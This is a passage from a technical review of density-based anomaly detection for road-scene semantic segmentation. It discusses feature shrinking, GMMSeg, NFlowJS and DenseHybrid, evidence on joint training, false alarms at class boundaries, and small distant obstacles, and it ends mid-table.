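Suppose the encoder multiplies all d features by a factor a below 1, and the density model adjusts to the new vectors. A small volume of feature space shrinks by a factor of a^d but holds the same probability, so the density rises:

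p_new(az) = p(z) / a^d

log p_new(az) = log p(z) − d ln a

Because ln a is negative, shrinking the features raises the log-density of every vector. Halving the values of 256 features adds 256 × 0.693, or about 177 nats (the nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Each further halving adds another 177, so the loss has no lower limit. For a Gaussian, the Mahalanobis distances stay the same because deviations and standard deviations shrink together, so the whole gain comes from ½ log det S, which falls by 177.

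If the encoder halves its features and the density model adjusts to match, every log-density rises by the same amount, so the ranking of the pixels, AP and FPR95 don't change. The classification loss doesn't prevent this shrinking, because the last layer can double its weights to restore the class scores. A flow's log-determinant doesn't offset it either, because it covers only the step from z to η, after the encoder has shrunk the features.

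Shrinking the features unevenly can remove information needed to detect anomalies. With 19 classes and a linear last layer, the softmax probabilities depend on at most 18 directions of the feature space. The encoder could halve the features along the other 238 directions and lower the NLL by 165 nats without changing any class probability. Rescaling alone would preserve the information in those directions, but the encoder can also lower the NLL by mapping different inputs to nearly the same values there. If a crate differs from asphalt mainly in those directions, this mapping gives them nearly the same features, which is called feature collapse.

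The size of the density also matters if a method uses it for more than ranking. Ancha, Osteen and Roy (2024) combine flow densities with evidential uncertainty for obstacles in *Deep evidential uncertainty estimation for semantic segmentation under out-of-distribution obstacles*, which *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites. Evidential methods estimate how much evidence supports each class. One general way to get this from a density is to treat it as a count of similar training examples:

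evidence for class c = N · p(z) · P(c|z)

Here N is the number of training vectors. The density sets the total evidence, and the classifier divides it among the classes. If the density loss reaches the encoder, halving the values of all 256 features multiplies the evidence by 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, and even an unknown object could appear to have ample support. The density loss can't shrink the features if the encoder is frozen or gradients stop at the features. An evidential detector therefore needs a fixed feature scale even more than a detector that only ranks pixels.

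### GMMSeg: mixtures in place of the softmax layer

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *GMMSeg*, replace the last layer of a segmenter with a Gaussian mixture for each class. They keep the two kinds of learning apart. The mixtures learn only from the density of the features, and the feature extractor learns only from the classification loss. Each training iteration has four steps:

1. The extractor computes the features, and an added layer compresses each vector to 64 numbers. Every class has five Gaussians with diagonal covariances, which makes 95 Gaussians for Cityscapes, with 64 means and 64 variances each.
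2. A sample of the new vectors, 100 pixels per class and image, joins a memory of vectors from earlier iterations. The memory holds about 32,000 vectors per Gaussian and drops the oldest first.
3. One round of expectation-maximization (EM) updates the Gaussians. EM first divides the vectors of a class among its five Gaussians, then recomputes each Gaussian's mean and variances from its share. The new values count for only 0.1% and the old ones for 99.9%, so the Gaussians follow the changing features slowly.
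4. The cross-entropy loss updates the extractor while the Gaussians stay fixed. The loss uses the class probabilities that follow from the mixtures by Bayes' rule, with all classes equally common: p(c|z) = p(z|c) / Σ p(z|c′).

The shrinking problem doesn't arise, because the extractor never receives the gradient of the negative log-likelihood. If the features shrink and the mixtures are rescaled to match, every class density is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in p(c|z).

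In step 3, Liang and colleagues use Sinkhorn EM, a variant of EM that gives each of the five Gaussians an equal share of the class's vectors. On ADE20K, it reached an overlap score of 46.0% with one round per iteration, while ordinary EM reached 42.7% with one round and 44.8% with ten. The equal shares may be a drawback for anomaly detection. If some part of a car makes up only 5% of the car pixels, no Gaussian can fit that part alone, since each has to cover 20%. The part's features could then have a low density even though the part is normal.

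On a new image, the predicted class is the one with the highest density, and the anomaly score is the negative of that density:

score = −max_c p(z|c)

Like the Mahalanobis distance, this score keeps the overall level of the densities, which cancels in the class probabilities.

#### Segmentation accuracy

GMMSeg slightly improves accuracy on the known classes. On Cityscapes, it raised the overlap score of DeepLabv3+ from 80.6% to 81.1% and that of SegFormer from 82.0% to 82.6%. Four other segmenters improved by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Speed fell from 14.2 to 13.4 images per second. The number of Gaussians per class had a modest effect on ADE20K, where the score was 44.2% with one, 46.0% with five and 45.7% with fifteen.

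#### Anomaly detection

These are the results on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images and on Road Anomaly, as AP and then FPR95 in percent. The first four scores use a segmenter with an ordinary softmax layer.

| Score | Lost and Found | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 6.0 / 45.6 | 20.6 / 68.4 |
| Softmax entropy | 13.9 / 44.9 | 22.4 / 68.2 |
| Highest class score, standardized | 36.6 / 14.5 | 25.8 / 49.7 |
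| Mahalanobis distance | 27.8 / 30.2 | 22.9 / 59.2 |
| GMMSeg with FCN | 32.9 / 16.1 | 24.5 / 57.0 |
| GMMSeg with DeepLabv3+ | 43.5 / 13.1 | 34.4 / 47.9 |
| GMMSeg with SegFormer | 50.0 / 12.6 | 57.7 / 44.3 |

Among the scores that use DeepLabv3+, GMMSeg has the best AP. On both sets, its FPR95 is less than two points better than that of the standardized class score, which needs no density model. The choice of segmenter matters about as much as the choice of score. Replacing DeepLabv3+ with SegFormer adds 23 points of AP on Road Anomaly, and with FCN, an older and weaker segmenter, GMMSeg falls below the standardized score.

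On the hidden Fishyscapes test sets, GMMSeg with DeepLabv3+ reached an AP of 55.6% and an FPR95 of 6.6% on Lost and Found, and 76.0% and 16.0% on Static. The single-layer flow of Blum and colleagues, also on DeepLabv3+, had an AP of 3.0% and an FPR95 of 32.9% on Lost and Found. The improvement is large, but joint training isn't the only difference. GMMSeg also models 64 features instead of a much longer vector, uses class labels to fit its densities, and has a segmenter that was trained differently.

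Results for Gaussians on frozen features also vary widely. The Mahalanobis distance has an AP of 27.8% in the table above, while Postels and colleagues got 3.1% with a mixture of two Gaussians per class. The two results come from different networks and probably different images, but the gap between them is wider than the 16 points between the Mahalanobis distance and GMMSeg.

#### What the controlled comparisons test

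Liang and colleagues also trained the mixtures and the extractor together with the cross-entropy loss alone, without EM. The overlap score on Cityscapes hardly changed (81.0% instead of 81.1%), but AP on Lost and Found dropped from 43.5% to 17.7%, and FPR95 rose from 13.1% to 51.8%. This is probably because cross-entropy depends only on the ratios between the class densities. Multiplying all the densities at a point in feature space by the same factor leaves the class probabilities there unchanged, so the training poorly determines the densities' overall level, which the anomaly score depends on.

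This is strong evidence that the Gaussians have to fit the features as a density. It doesn't show the value of joint training, because both versions train the extractor through the mixtures.

For a more direct comparison, Liang and colleagues fitted mixtures to the features of a softmax segmenter that was already trained. The overlap score on ADE20K was 31.6%, against 46.0% with joint training. However, this score measures only how well the mixtures classify pixels. A detector with a frozen network can keep its softmax layer for the classes and use the Gaussians only for anomalies, as Mukhoti and colleagues do. Anomaly scores for the mixtures fitted afterwards would have been more useful here, but Liang and colleagues don't report them.

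### NFlowJS: a flow that generates negatives

In *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*, Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024) use a flow to produce synthetic negatives, because photographs of unrelated objects may resemble the test anomalies. The idea goes back to *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (2020), which also trained the flow and the segmenter jointly.

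The flow in NFlowJS models small image patches, not feature vectors. The segmenter and the flow first train separately on ordinary road images. Joint training then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a patch size between 16 and 216 pixels and draw random values from a standard normal distribution.
2. Run the flow backwards to turn these values into an image patch x⁻.
3. Paste the patch at a random place in a road image, which gives a mixed image x′. Keep the crop x_c that the patch replaced.
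4. Train the segmenter to predict the correct classes on the normal pixels and equal probabilities for all classes on the pasted ones.
5. Train the flow to give the crop x_c a high likelihood and to generate patches on which the segmenter is uncertain.

The two losses are

L_seg = −Σ_normal log p(y|x′) + λ Σ_pasted JS(U, p)

L_flow = −log p_flow(x_c) + λ Σ_pasted JS(U, p)

Here y is the correct class of a pixel, p is the segmenter's list of class probabilities, U gives every class the same probability, and λ is 0.03. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average m = (U + p)/2:

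JS(U, p) = ½ Σ U log(U/m) + ½ Σ p log(p/m)

The sums run over the classes. The divergence is zero if the segmenter gives every class the same probability, and it grows with confidence.

The flow generates the patch's pixels, so the gradient of the divergence can pass back through the segmenter and the patch to the flow's weights. This gradient moves the generated patches away from content that the segmenter recognizes, while the likelihood term pulls them towards real street content, so they should end up near the edge of the normal data. They don't necessarily look like unknown objects, because a segmenter can also be uncertain between two known classes.

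The features can't shrink to lower the flow's loss, because the likelihood term concerns pixel values, which the segmenter doesn't control.

#### Why not a simpler divergence?

Earlier methods often used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ U log(U/p), where U is the uniform distribution over classes and p is the segmenter's prediction. This divergence has no upper limit, so it can become very large when the flow generates a patch that looks like real road and the segmenter is rightly confident. For a pixel with a score of 6 for road and 0 for the other 18 classes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 2.8 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.50. If the road score rises to 12, the Kullback-Leibler divergence rises to 8.4, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises only to 0.59, almost its maximum for 19 classes. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a few road-like patches could therefore dominate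 the training and make the segmenter uncertain about real roads.

On the AnomalyTrack validation images, changing only the training loss to the Jensen-Shannon divergence raised AP from 57.5% to 63.0% and lowered FPR95 from 29.0% to 22.8%.

#### The final score

Scoring a new image does not use the flow. Grcić and colleagues divide the segmenter's class scores by a temperature of 2, apply the softmax and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the resulting probabilities and a uniform distribution. A small divergence marks an anomaly. Their printed score is the divergence itself, so it must be negated for a high value to mean "anomalous". Scoring adds 7.8 milliseconds to the segmenter's 46.5.

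NFlowJS is therefore a softmax detector with better training, not a density detector. It still misses a crate that the segmenter confidently labels as road, although training on synthetic negatives makes such confident errors less likely.

#### Generators and pre-training

Grcić and colleagues compared three sources of negatives without pre-training the generator. The first row below uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a second network, and the second row uses a Gaussian mixture that produces feature vectors instead of images. The last two rows show the flow with other kinds of pre-training. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, on the validation images.

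| Source of negatives | Pre-training | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network | segmenter | 56.1 / 26.1 | 80.8 / 3.6 |
| Gaussian mixture on features | segmenter | 56.7 / 28.0 | 81.8 / 3.9 |
| Flow | segmenter | 61.4 / 21.7 | 94.9 / 0.1 |
| Flow | none | 56.9 / 27.8 | 90.5 / 1.0 |
| Flow | segmenter and flow | 63.3 / 19.8 | 95.8 / 0.1 |

The flow is the best of the three generators. Grcić and colleagues attribute this to likelihood training, which penalizes a flow for missing any kind of normal content, whereas an adversarial generator can succeed while producing only a narrow range of images.

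Joint training from the start works worst of the three schedules. Most of the improvement comes from training the segmenter on the ordinary classes before introducing any negatives. None of the rows uses a flow that stays fixed during the joint stage, so these results don't show how much the gradient from the segmenter to the flow contributes.

### DenseHybrid with synthetic negatives

*DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) combines a density with a classifier that separates normal from anomalous pixels. The original method needs real negatives. *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data* (Grcić and Šegvić, 2023) adds a flow like NFlowJS's to supply synthetic ones.

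The density in the score comes from the segmenter, not the flow. It is the unnormalized density p̂(x) = exp(−E), where E is the free energy of the class scores, which FlowEneDet also uses.

The true density would be p̂(x)/Z, where Z is a constant that nobody can compute in practice, because it sums over all possible images. A small additional output estimates P(out|x), the probability that the pixel is anomalous. The final score is

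score = log P(out|x) − log p̂(x)

Suppose the additional output gives both a crate and a patch of asphalt a probability of 1%. If log p̂ is 6.04 for the crate and 12.04 for the asphalt, their scores are −10.6 and −16.6, so the crate still ranks as more anomalous. On the Fishyscapes validation images, Grcić and Šegvić found that the combined score did better than p̂ alone, which did better than the additional output alone. The order was the same with real and synthetic negatives.

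#### The losses

To train the density, they raise it on normal pixels and lower it on negatives:

L_x = E_in[−log p(x)] − E_out[−log p(x)]

E_in and E_out are averages over normal and negative pixels. Each log p(x) contains −log Z, and the two copies cancel, so training doesn't require Z. Leaving out the weights of the individual terms, the complete loss for the segmenter is

L = −E_in[log P(y|x) + log P(in|x)] − E_out[log P(out|x) − log p̂(x)]

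The density objective has no separate term for normal pixels here, because the classification loss already raises the score of the correct class. This leaves a small loophole, similar to the shrinking of features, in which the total loss falls if all 19 class scores drop by the same constant. The classification loss stays the same, but log p̂ falls on the negatives. This shift doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, and a low weight on the density term probably limits it.

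The flow uses the same kind of loss as NFlowJS, with a likelihood term for real crops and a divergence term for generated patches.

#### Real and synthetic negatives

The table combines the results of Grcić and Šegvić with those of NFlowJS. Both methods use DeepLabv3+ on the two Fishyscapes datasets and a smaller network, LDN-121, on the others. StreetHazards contains simulated driving scenes. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95.

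| Test set | NFlowJS | DenseHybrid, synthetic negatives | DenseHybrid, real negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack | 56.9 / 34.7 | 51.5 / 33.2 | 78.0 / 9.8 |
| ObstacleTrack | 85.5 / 0.4 | 64.0 / 0.6 | 87.1 / 0.2 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 89.3 / 0.7 | 78.8 / 1.1 | 78.7 / 2.1 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 43.7 / 8.6 | 51.8 / 11.5 | 43.9 / 6.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 54.7 / 10.0 | 54.7 / 15.5 | 72.3 / 5.5 |
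| StreetHazards | 22.2 / 16.2 | 19.7 / 17.4 | 30.2 / 13.0 |

Real negatives improve DenseHybrid's AP by 26 points on AnomalyTrack and 23 on ObstacleTrack. They don't improve AP on either of the two sets of small obstacles from LostAndFound, and they lower it by 8 points on one. This would fit the worry that real negatives help most when the test anomalies resemble them, although differences in object size and scenery could also play a part. The flow's patches contain no recognizable objects, and Grcić and Šegvić acknowledge that a flow trained on traffic scenes can't be expected to generate a sofa.

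Synthetic negatives can be the better choice for unusual kinds of images. Grcić and colleagues trained a segmenter on aerial photographs of Brasília and treated boats and harbours as unknown. With the same method, synthetic negatives gave an AP of 44.1% and an FPR95 of 8.8%, compared with 38.4% and 12.5% for objects pasted from ADE20K. The pasted objects had been photographed from the ground, so they poorly represented things seen from above. This advantage may well disappear on road images, which are also taken from the ground.

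The first two columns also show that adding a density to the score doesn't reliably help. NFlowJS has the higher AP on four of the six sets and the lower FPR95 on five, although its score contains no explicit density. The results come from two different papers, so training details may explain part of the difference.

### Does joint training itself help?

Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2023) come closest to separating the effects in *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data*. They trained several variants of a small, fast segmenter on StreetHazards. In the table, "outlier loss" is the loss on the output P(out|x), and "density loss" is the term with log p̂. All rows use the DenseHybrid score, and every flow is also trained on the likelihood of real crops.

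| Density loss for the segmenter | Negatives | Other losses that train the flow | AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | real | (no flow) | 24.6 / 16.5 |
| yes | real | (no flow) | 23.8 / 18.8 |
| no | synthetic | none | 12.1 / 21.7 |
| yes | synthetic | outlier loss | 15.6 / 22.8 |
| yes | synthetic | outlier and density losses | 16.7 / 19.3 |
| yes | synthetic | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 16.6 / 21.8 |

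With real negatives, the density loss makes the results slightly worse in this experiment. Without that loss, including p̂ in the score as well as P(out|x) raises AP from 22.5% to 24.6% and lowers FPR95 from 31.3% to 16.5%. So the class scores of an ordinary segmenter with an outlier output already contain a usable density. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić suspect that the small network lacks the capacity for both tasks. Its overlap score on the known classes was also one point lower with the density loss.

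With synthetic negatives, AP rises from 12.1% to between 15.6% and 16.7% when the segmenter and the flow influence each other more closely. But these variants add both the density loss for the segmenter and a gradient from the segmenter to the flow, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. The cleanest comparison is between the two variants that differ only in whether the density loss also trains the flow. Training the flow with this loss adds 1.1 points of AP and lowers FPR95 by 3.5 points. This is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated dataset and one small network, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs.

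A density model can also do very well on frozen features. Without pasted objects, FlowCLAS is just a flow trained by likelihood on a frozen transformer, and it had an AP of 62.6% and an FPR95 of 7.2% on Lost and Found. GMMSeg with SegFormer had an AP of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 12.6% on the validation images of that set. This doesn't prove that freezing is better, because the transformer in FlowCLAS learned from different data.

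Joint training can produce good detectors, and GMMSeg does so without losing accuracy on the known classes. But the evidence doesn't yet show that these detectors are good because of joint training. A fair test would fit the same five Gaussians per class to 64 features of a frozen segmenter, train the same architecture as GMMSeg, and compare the two on real obstacles over several runs. The flow-based methods still need a control in which a pre-trained flow keeps generating patches but receives no gradient from the segmenter, with every other loss unchanged.

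## Why do class boundaries cause false alarms?

Anomaly scores often rise along the border between two classes, such as road and sidewalk, even though the segmenter learned both. One cause is blended features, which are feature vectors that the network computes from image content of two or more classes. Whether a blended feature causes a false alarm depends on how far apart the classes are in feature space and whether the density model was trained on similar blends.

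### How one vector comes to mix two classes

The stride alone causes some mixing. On a stride-16 map, each vector represents a 16 × 16 pixel square. A vertical edge running the full height of a 1,024-pixel-high image passes through 64 of these squares, unless it falls exactly between two columns.

The receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a vector, is usually much larger than the square. A vector can therefore contain information about a car even if its square shows only road. Delić and colleagues note that the receptive field of a convolutional network grows with depth, while a transformer's attention uses the whole image from the start.

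Later layers can add to the mixing. Hölle and colleagues limit this by building their classifier from layers that process one location at a time, so normal neighbours don't influence the score of a small anomaly. This can't undo any earlier mixing inside the transformer, which works on patches 14 pixels wide.

Interpolation also blends neighbouring feature vectors. Postels and colleagues enlarge the feature map before they compute densities, so a pixel between a road vector and a car vector gets an average of the two. Angus and colleagues instead compute the Mahalanobis distances on the coarse map and then enlarge the scores. An average of two low scores is still low, so this order adds no further false alarms.

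Scores based on the segmenter's output have the same weakness. In both segmenters that Angus and colleagues tested, the last step before the softmax enlarges the map of class scores. If one location scores 10 for road and 0 for car, and its neighbour has the reverse, the pixel halfway between them gets 5 for each. Its softmax confidence is 50%, its highest class score is 5 instead of 10, and its energy, the score that FlowEneDet uses, is −5.7 instead of −10.0. All three values make the pixel look more anomalous than the locations on either side.

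Labels are also least reliable at borders. An annotator's outline can be a few pixels off, which adds to the errors from shrinking the label map.

### A simple model of a blend

A small calculation shows when a blend looks anomalous. It is only an illustration, since real networks don't simply average their inputs. Two classes have normal distributions with the same covariance S, and their means lie a Mahalanobis distance D apart. A blended feature is the average of one independent draw from each class:

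z = ½ (x_A + x_B)

The mean of z lies halfway between the class means, at a distance of D/2 from each. Averaging two independent draws also halves the covariance, so the random part of the squared distance averages d/2 instead of d. The expected squared distance from z to either class mean is therefore

D²/4 + d/2

With 32 features, 95% of the vectors in a single class have a squared distance below about 46.2. The results below use this value as the threshold and the squared distance to the nearer class as the score.

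| Distance D between the classes | Expected squared distance to either class | Share of even blends above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | almost none |
| 10 | 41 | about 2% |
| 15 | 72 | about 99% |
| 20 | 116 | practically all |

Better-separated classes thus make blends look more anomalous. At D = 10, an even blend triggers a false alarm less than 5% of the time, which is the rate for a vector from a single class. At D = 15, nearly every even blend triggers one. Training a segmenter rewards separation between classes, so improving the features for classification could cause more false alarms at class boundaries.

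Uneven blends are less of a problem. If a share w of the vector comes from class A, the expected squared distance to A is

(1 − w)² D² + d (w² + (1 − w)²)

At D = 20, a blend with 90% road has an expected squared distance of 30 from the road mean, slightly below the average of 32 for pure road. The expected distance exceeds the threshold only when each class contributes at least about 26%. On an interpolated stride-16 map, this happens in a strip about 8 pixels wide along the border.

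Assuming independence may make blends look more normal than they are. Blur or shade at one spot can shift both halves of a blend in the same direction. If the two draws share all their random deviation, averaging no longer reduces it, and the expected squared distance becomes D²/4 + d. At D = 10, this distance is 57, which exceeds the threshold.

A blend can also be close to the mean of a third class. For example, a mixture of road and building might resemble sidewalk, and then get a low anomaly score and the wrong class.

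### Should the density model learn from blends?

The model above assumes that the densities describe pure classes. A density model that is also trained on blended features can score them as normal.

SAFe excludes most patches that span a class boundary with a purity filter, which keeps a training patch only if one label covers more than 90% of it. Delić and colleagues credit this rule to PixOOD. The Fishyscapes flow needs no class labels and has no such filter, so it can learn common blends of classes as normal.

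#### What the filter gains

The purity filter keeps each class density compact. Suppose there are 32 features, D = 20, and 10% of the vectors labelled road are even blends of road and car. Without the filter, these blends would pull the fitted road mean one unit towards car and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 10.

| Test vector | Squared distance, pure training vectors | Squared distance, 10% blends in training |
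|---|---|---|
| Even blend of road and car | 116 | 24 |
| Unknown object with features halfway between road and car | 132 | 41 |

The 95% threshold is about 46 for the first fit and 47 for the second. Fitting the Gaussian to blends removes the false alarm but also makes the detector miss the unknown object. With the purity filter, the Gaussian detects the object and still raises the false alarm.

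A flow can be more selective than a Gaussian because it can place a separate cluster of density where the blends lie. Even if that cluster is rare, the NLL of its vectors would not stand out. If it has the same shape as the main cluster, its NLL is 4.6 higher when it holds 1% of the vectors and 6.9 higher when it holds 0.1%. Both increases are smaller than the standard deviation of the NLL among ordinary 256-dimensional Gaussian vectors, which is about 11.

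A flow needs enough examples of a class border to find the cluster its features form. The 19 Cityscapes classes form 171 pairs, and some pairs rarely touch. Road meets sidewalk in almost every image, for example, while a train rarely meets a traffic sign. A flow trained on all locations should therefore raise fewer false alarms at common borders than at unusual ones. An unknown object can still go undetected if its features fall into one of these clusters, or into the thin bridges of density that a flow leaves between separate classes.

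#### What the filter discards

The 90% rule is strict near class borders. If a straight vertical edge crosses a 16-pixel patch at a random position, the patch passes only when the edge is within 1.6 pixels of its left or right side. The filter therefore discards 80% of such patches.

Thin classes lose the most training patches. A vertical pole 12 pixels wide fills at most 75% of a 16-pixel patch, so none of its patches pass. If the stride-32 flow uses patches as wide as its stride, a pole must be at least 29 pixels wide to pass. The flow then learns the pole class only from poles close to the camera, so more distant ones may look anomalous.

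The filter also checks only the labels inside the patch, so a patch of pure road beside a car passes even though its vector may contain information from the car. The indoor filter of Marchal and colleagues was stricter because it also took a feature's surroundings into account.

#### Is there a direct comparison?

Measuring the filter's effect directly would require training the same flow with and without it and counting false alarms near borders. In their ablations, Delić and colleagues vary the encoder, the feature maps, the flow and the class conditioning, but not the filter. Comparing the scores of SAFe and the Fishyscapes flow can't isolate the filter's effect, because the two methods differ in too many other ways.

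The same ablations give some indirect evidence on stride. Over three validation sets, a single flow had a mean AP of 66.8% and an FPR95 of 10.2% on the stride-16 ConvNeXt map, compared with 68.7% and 7.8% on the stride-32 map. If the mixing inside each square were the main source of error, the finer map should do better. But the stride-32 map comes from a deeper layer, and its richer features may outweigh the extra mixing.

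### Where do the false alarms lie?

#### Boundaries in pictures and in metrics

Angus and colleagues saw highlighted class boundaries in all their example outputs. They tried to remove them with erosion, dilation and other classical image filters, but this improved performance by only about 0.001. They conclude that every method they compared confuses boundary pixels with anomalous ones. However, their example images show softmax confidence, softmax entropy and mutual information (a measure of disagreement between dropout runs), but not the Mahalanobis score, so the evidence of this problem is weaker for density scores than for softmax scores.

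*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger effect. Its method standardizes the highest class score within each predicted class. On its own, this standardized score had an AP of 27.6% and an FPR95 of 15.5% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. Replacing the scores near predicted class borders with those of nearby pixels raised AP to 31.6% and lowered FPR95 to 14.6%.

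FPR95 fell by 0.88 points, or about 6% of the false positives at 95% recall, which gives a rough estimate of the share of false alarms near borders. The true share could be higher, because a replacement score can itself be above the threshold. The estimate is also indirect, because replacing scores at the edges of real obstacles moves the threshold.

#### Why the two results differ

The share of anomalous pixels could explain much of the difference between 4 points of AP and 0.001. In one million pixels with 0.3% anomalies, as on Lost and Found, a detector with 50% recall finds 1,500 anomalous pixels. At 27.6% precision, it also raises about 3,930 false alarms. Removing 690 of them, about the number of pixels in a strip 8 pixels wide and 86 pixels long, raises the precision to 31.6%.

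In the SUN test of Angus and colleagues, normal pixels outnumbered anomalous ones by only three to one. One million pixels would therefore include 250,000 anomalous ones, of which 125,000 are detected at 50% recall. If precision is also 50%, removing the same 690 false alarms raises precision by 0.0014. This example is only illustrative, because the number of removable pixels also varies between tests, but it shows that clearly visible lines of false alarms can have almost no effect on AP.

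The test design may have hidden more of the benefit. On the Indian roads, Angus and colleagues counted only cars and auto-rickshaws, so false alarms along a kerb didn't affect the score. Chan and colleagues likewise don't count false alarms in void regions. Erosion can also remove the edges of real anomalies, which would cancel part of the gain.

#### An upper limit for weak detectors

For a weak detector, boundaries can account for only a small part of FPR95. When Jung and colleagues tested plain softmax confidence on Lost and Found, it flagged 45.6% of the normal pixels at 95% recall. Even if strips along all class boundaries covered 10% of the normal pixels and the detector flagged all of them, they would make up only 22% of the false alarms.

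Jung and colleagues also applied the thresholds for 95% recall to ordinary Cityscapes images and counted every flagged pixel as a segmentation error. The overlap score fell from 80.3% to 19.2% with softmax confidence and to 26.2% with the highest class score. Thin strips of false alarms along boundaries could greatly lower the scores of narrow classes such as pole, but such a large drop in the average suggests that the detectors also flagged wide areas. With their complete method, which also smooths the scores, the overlap score was 68.7%.

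Adding the same border replacement and smoothing to softmax confidence raised AP by 1.1 points but made FPR95 3.2 points worse. Adding them to the unstandardized highest class score made both measures worse. Errors at borders were evidently not the main weakness of these scores.

Borders can matter much more for a strong detector. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, add a small module to a frozen segmenter and train it with pasted objects to raise the energy of anomalies. They then counted false alarms on normal Cityscapes images with about 1.8 million labelled pixels each, using a fixed energy threshold of zero:

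| Training of the module | False-positive pixels per image | Share of labelled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight on the anomaly loss, with contrastive training | 1,949 | 0.11% |
| Usual weight | 4,361 | 0.24% |
| Double weight | 10,785 | 0.60% |
| Triple weight | 19,837 | 1.10% |

A strip 4 pixels wide along 500 pixels of border covers 2,000 pixels, so borders could account for all of the best version's false alarms, but Liu and colleagues don't report where the false alarms are.

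#### Other locations

Several papers describe the problem without measuring it. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) calls false positives a main problem of anomaly segmentation, "particularly around object boundaries". *Anomaly Discovery in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation Comparison Networks* (2021) shows high anomaly scores near edges, such as the outline of a tree, both for softmax confidence and for a method that compares the image with a synthetic copy. The segmenter often assigns the wrong class near edges, so a high score there can correctly indicate an error.

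False alarms also occur well away from class boundaries. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows the existing detector RbA flagging roadside vegetation and distant buildings. Angus and colleagues show high softmax entropy in the shade of a building and at the far end of a road.

None of these studies sorts a density score's false alarms by distance from the nearest class border. This would be simple to measure, since the benchmarks' labels already contain many of the borders. Comparing the share of false alarms within, say, 8 pixels of a border with the share of normal pixels there would show whether false alarms are more frequent near borders than elsewhere.

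### Does density separate ambiguity from novelty?

A pixel can be hard to classify because it lies between two familiar classes or because the training data contained nothing like it. Researchers call uncertainty from ambiguity or noise aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of training data epistemic. Training on images of crates can reduce epistemic uncertainty about crates, but a pixel that is half road and half sidewalk will stay ambiguous however many images of kerbs are added.

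An anomaly detector should respond only to novelty. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* points out that softmax-type uncertainty is often high at object boundaries, where no single label is certain, rather than on anomalies. Dropout methods can reduce this problem by separating uncertainty due to novelty from uncertainty due to ambiguous labels. However, according to the same paper, they still produce many false positives, and their uncertain areas often don't match the anomalous objects.

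Mukhoti and colleagues claim that feature density captures novelty while softmax entropy captures ambiguity. Their evidence about edges is four example images from Pascal VOC. In the first two, softmax entropy is high along the edges of objects, while the density indicates little novelty. Mukhoti and colleagues don't measure the density at boundaries, and their numerical tests check whether uncertain predictions tend to be wrong, which doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from ambiguity or from novelty.

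Whether the claim holds depends on the feature space. In the toy example of Hölle and colleagues, the two class means are only 0.8 standard deviations apart. Both classes are equally likely at the midpoint, so a classifier's entropy is highest there. The density of training data is also highest there, as Mukhoti and colleagues would expect.

For two equally common normal distributions with the same spread, the density peaks at the midpoint only if the means are at most two standard deviations apart. If the means are 10 standard deviations apart, the classifier is just as uncertain at the midpoint, but the density there is about 134,000 times lower than at either mean, so an ambiguous point also looks novel.

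When classes are well separated, the density score can raise a false alarm at a border where softmax confidence would not. In the earlier model with 32 features and D = 20, a blend of 60% road and 40% car has an expected squared distance to the road mean of 81, far above the threshold of 46.2. The average log-odds in favour of road are (0.6 − 0.5) · 20² = 40, so the softmax that matches these Gaussians gives road a probability of almost 1.

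Training on blends can make the claim of Mukhoti and colleagues true again, because it adds density between the classes. They describe no filter against mixed pixels, so blends may have widened their Gaussians and made the edges look normal. But Angus and colleagues describe no such filter either, and they still list the Mahalanobis distance among the methods that confuse boundaries with anomalies. The two studies use different datasets, segmenters and ways of computing the class means, so comparing them doesn't show which of these choices explains the disagreement.

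Training with pasted objects is another way to separate class boundaries from anomalies. A classifier that distinguishes only normal from anomalous features, like that of Hölle and colleagues, is trained on images with many ordinary borders, all labelled normal. It doesn't distinguish road from sidewalk, so ambiguity between them shouldn't raise a pixel's anomaly score. Borders between a known class and an unknown object remain ambiguous. For example, a vector that blends crate and road contains evidence for both normal and anomalous, so the edge of the crate can be classified as normal even when its centre isn't.

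## Why are small and distant regions hard to score?

An obstacle far from the camera can be so small in the image that every feature vector covering part of it also covers road. This blending, which causes false alarms at class borders, here pulls the obstacle's features towards those of road and lowers its anomaly score. The distance at which this happens depends on the camera and the network's stride.

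### How many pixels does an obstacle cover?

A camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, shows an object of height H at distance Z with an image height of

h = f · H / Z

The focal length of the Cityscapes camera is about 2,262 pixels. A box 30 cm high and wide therefore appears 68 pixels high at 10 m, 14 pixels at 50 m and 7 pixels at 100 m. Its area in the image shrinks with the square of the distance, from about 4,600 pixels at 10 m to 46 at 100 m.

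A location on a stride-16 map represents a cell of 16 × 16 pixels. The table applies the previous section's blending model to the cell that contains most of the box, and assumes that the rest of the cell is road. As before, there are 32 features, the two means are a Mahalanobis distance of 20 apart, and 95% of pure road vectors have a squared distance below 46.2.

| Distance | Height of the box | Largest share of a cell | Expected squared distance to road | Above the threshold? |
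|---|---|---|---|---|
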